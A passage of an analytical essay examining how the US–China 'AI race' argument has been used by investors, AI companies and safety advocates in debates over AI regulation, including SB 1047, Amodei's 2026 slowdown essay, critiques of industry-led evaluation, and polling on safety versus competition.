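Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supports the center where the article's author works. Its account of the foundation's role is more credible because it has little reason to embarrass its main funder. A reader might still wonder whether Transformer is harder on investors than on safety groups.

### The campaign against safety rules

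In a 2023 essay opposing AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The following year his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website to defeat SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

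OpenAI made the most use of the race argument in its 2025 comments on Trump's planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and reports that every policy proposal refers to it, including those for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Looser copyright rules would help OpenAI even if it had no Chinese rival.

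The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, took the argument to the public that year. In *Why Do We Need AGI?*, Costigan describes one of its advertisements, in which the screen turns red, a voice says that "China has a darker vision of AI", and the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing appears. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

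In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two more super PACs. Safety advocates now have super PACs too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) urges the US and China to make AI safety a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, another pro-safety super PAC.

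By spring 2026 the industry's allies were citing the threat from China to argue against almost any obstacle the industry faced. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel with two Chinese scientists on the existential threat from AI, critics accused him of falling for Chinese propaganda. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. Some people suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centers, an idea Capelouto calls far-fetched.

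Safety-minded groups used the race argument mainly to win chip controls, while investors and companies used it mainly to avoid rules and get public money. The argument suits the investors and companies better. An official who thinks only about the gap between the United States and China will favor chip controls because they slow China down, and will oppose safety tests because they slow Americans down.

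Even chip controls are vulnerable when they cost American companies sales. In October 2025, Phenomenal World described how the consensus that put national security above sales to rivals was breaking down because American technology companies wanted customers abroad. Two months later, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations discussed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The administration still talked about a race, but David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had redefined winning it as getting the world to use American technology, so selling chips to China could count as progress.

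### September 2026

Amodei's first pacing essay is the best test so far of whether warning about China hurts the case for safety, because in it he both warned about China and asked for a slower pace. He promised that companies could coordinate a slowdown without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with him.

Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, write that when reporters asked Trump about an AI slowdown, he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that wouldn't happen. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." A day later he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" and, according to Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*,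 said a strong and smart president was all the protection AI required.

Amodei found little support elsewhere. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was too divided to act. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei, however, had proposed only a slowdown.

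Leavy (2026) makes the hawks' case in more detail in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. He thinks a country can win the race either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. The plan does have a real drawback for open-weight development, because Amodei wants someone to be able to stop a dangerous model, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded its weights. But Leavy's two ways of winning conflict. If an American company published the weights of its best model, Chinese labs could have it the same day, and the United States would lose much of its lead in the race to superintelligence.

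Critics of Amodei can say that he had already conceded the main point. He agreed with Trump that China must not lead, so they differed only over how much caution was compatible with an American lead, and a president who doubts the dangers will say very little. But Trump might have said the same about any slowdown. His AI Action Plan had declared a race for global dominance 14 months earlier, and nothing in his replies suggests that he got the idea from Amodei. The episode does weaken one reason for safety advocates to talk tough about China, the hope that doing so will lead hawks to trust them on safety.

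The language also put off some people who might have been sympathetic. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, grants that Amodei is better on regulation and safety than his rivals, but accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a DeepSeek researcher who fears what powerful AI will do to society and feels trapped in an arms race, but who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

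About a week after the essay, the Guardian published *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), the Guardian observed that Trump was repeating what the AI industry had said for years, and attributed the industry's fear of China to economic self-interest and sincere hawkishness. Experts told the newspaper that Anthropic had tied AI safety to economic competition by demanding strict chip controls while promoting safety agreements, though people could discuss the two issues separately. Guancha also praises Beijing at length, but the experts' criticism doesn't depend on that praise. A senator who supports safety testing but wants American firms to sell chips abroad, for instance, would have to reject half of what Anthropic asks for.

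### Whose interests the argument serves

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, objects more to Amodei's role than to his views on China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the head of an AI company should not set the pace. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic and that the company would drop any that got in its way. He also thinks Anthropic wants the government to make its competitors adopt practices Anthropic already follows.

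Karpf's example is the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators are paid as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they are paid a fifth of that, they will eventually apply to work there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

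This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation. It is weaker against the laws Amodei proposed in November, which would let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that suggests it.

Almost everyone in the dispute over China takes the position that suits their business, so self-interest doesn't settle who is right. Anthropic supports chip controls, which hold back Chinese companies that compete with it on price, while Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, calls them misguided. Shortly after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, industries that would profit from the build-out he recommended. A critic writing for NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, says OpenAI's reports on covert Chinese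 operations help its lobbying. The reports may help even if every operation was real.

A company's positions are better evidence of what its leaders believe when they cost the company money. Anthropic gave up customers when it barred Chinese-owned companies, and it lost government business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Both decisions suggest that its leaders mean what they say, though neither shows that they are right about China.

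### The case for talking about China

Safety advocates can reply that politicians would worry about China whatever advocates said. In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defense circles took notice at once. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI didn't mention China, but Schmidt still answered that a pause would "simply benefit China". Opponents of a slowdown raised China again in 2026, this time against a plan that stressed it.

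They can also point out that national security arguments led to the chip controls, which Washington tightened again in November 2026. These arguments also drew attention to the security of AI labs, which had been poor. Better security helps safety even if nobody is racing, since a company can't pause or correct a model that someone else has stolen. An appeal that mentioned only the risk of losing control of AI might have persuaded fewer members of the intelligence committees.

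The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that treating AI as a national security issue also encourages the government to exclude foreigners and to review and license American models. In June 2026, for example, an order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The race argument can therefore lead to regulation as well as prevent it, but officials who regulate to win the race will care more about secrecy than about whether a model is safe.

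The claim that a safety plan must address rivalry to win support is more doubtful, at least among voters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. But RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, so they could give a high number without weighing it against anything else. When voters had to choose in Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. In 2024, TIME had reported similar skepticism about an unregulated race.

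Some of these polls come from interested parties. A coalition of artists' groups commissioned the one that Jones (2026) reported in March in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation but tried to be fair by pairing most options with the strongest objection to each. The poll found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. An academic experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that people on average favored safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

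According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats say it is important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Safety advocates may therefore need to address China to reach Republican politicians, even though most voters don't require it.

### What would show cause

Safety advocates and their opponents have both used the race argument. To show that the advocates weakened their own cause, a critic would need evidence that their warnings about China made people more receptive to arguments against safety rules.

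An experiment could measure this in the public. Researchers would describe a safety plan to all participants and warn a random half about China. They would then give a random half of each group the opponents' reply that the plan lets China win. The numbers below are invented to show the results the critics should expect.

| Support for the plan | Without the reply | With the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
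| Safety case alone | 60% | 52% |
| Safety case and China warning | 64% | 49% |

In this example, the warning about China first raises support by 4 points, but the opponents' reply then lowers it by 15 points instead of 8, leaving the plan 3 points worse off than it would have been without the warning. A campaign that tested its message without the reply would wrongly conclude that talking about China helped. Reliably detecting the difference between an 8-point loss and a 15-point loss would take about 6,400 people, more than six times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed.

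No experiment seems to have directly tested how the race argument affects safety policy. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey experiment, Americans read short messages about AI and China before giving their views. A nationalist message did little to change those views, but a message about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. This suggests that people don't simply accept talk of a race, and that warnings about racing can change their views. However, a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The writer acknowledges that the study was about the public, not political leaders.

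Congress has only 535 members, too few for an experiment of this size. Lobbying letters, meeting notes and interviews with former staff would be better evidence. The critics' case would be much stronger if they showed that a lawmaker who was ready to vote for a safety bill changed sides after opponents quoted a safety advocate on China.

Votes and vetoes suggest that the China argument is less decisive than either side believes. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and his message didn't mention China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Cruz and others had argued that such laws would help China. Two months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But SB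 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and the public record doesn't show whether fear of China contributed.
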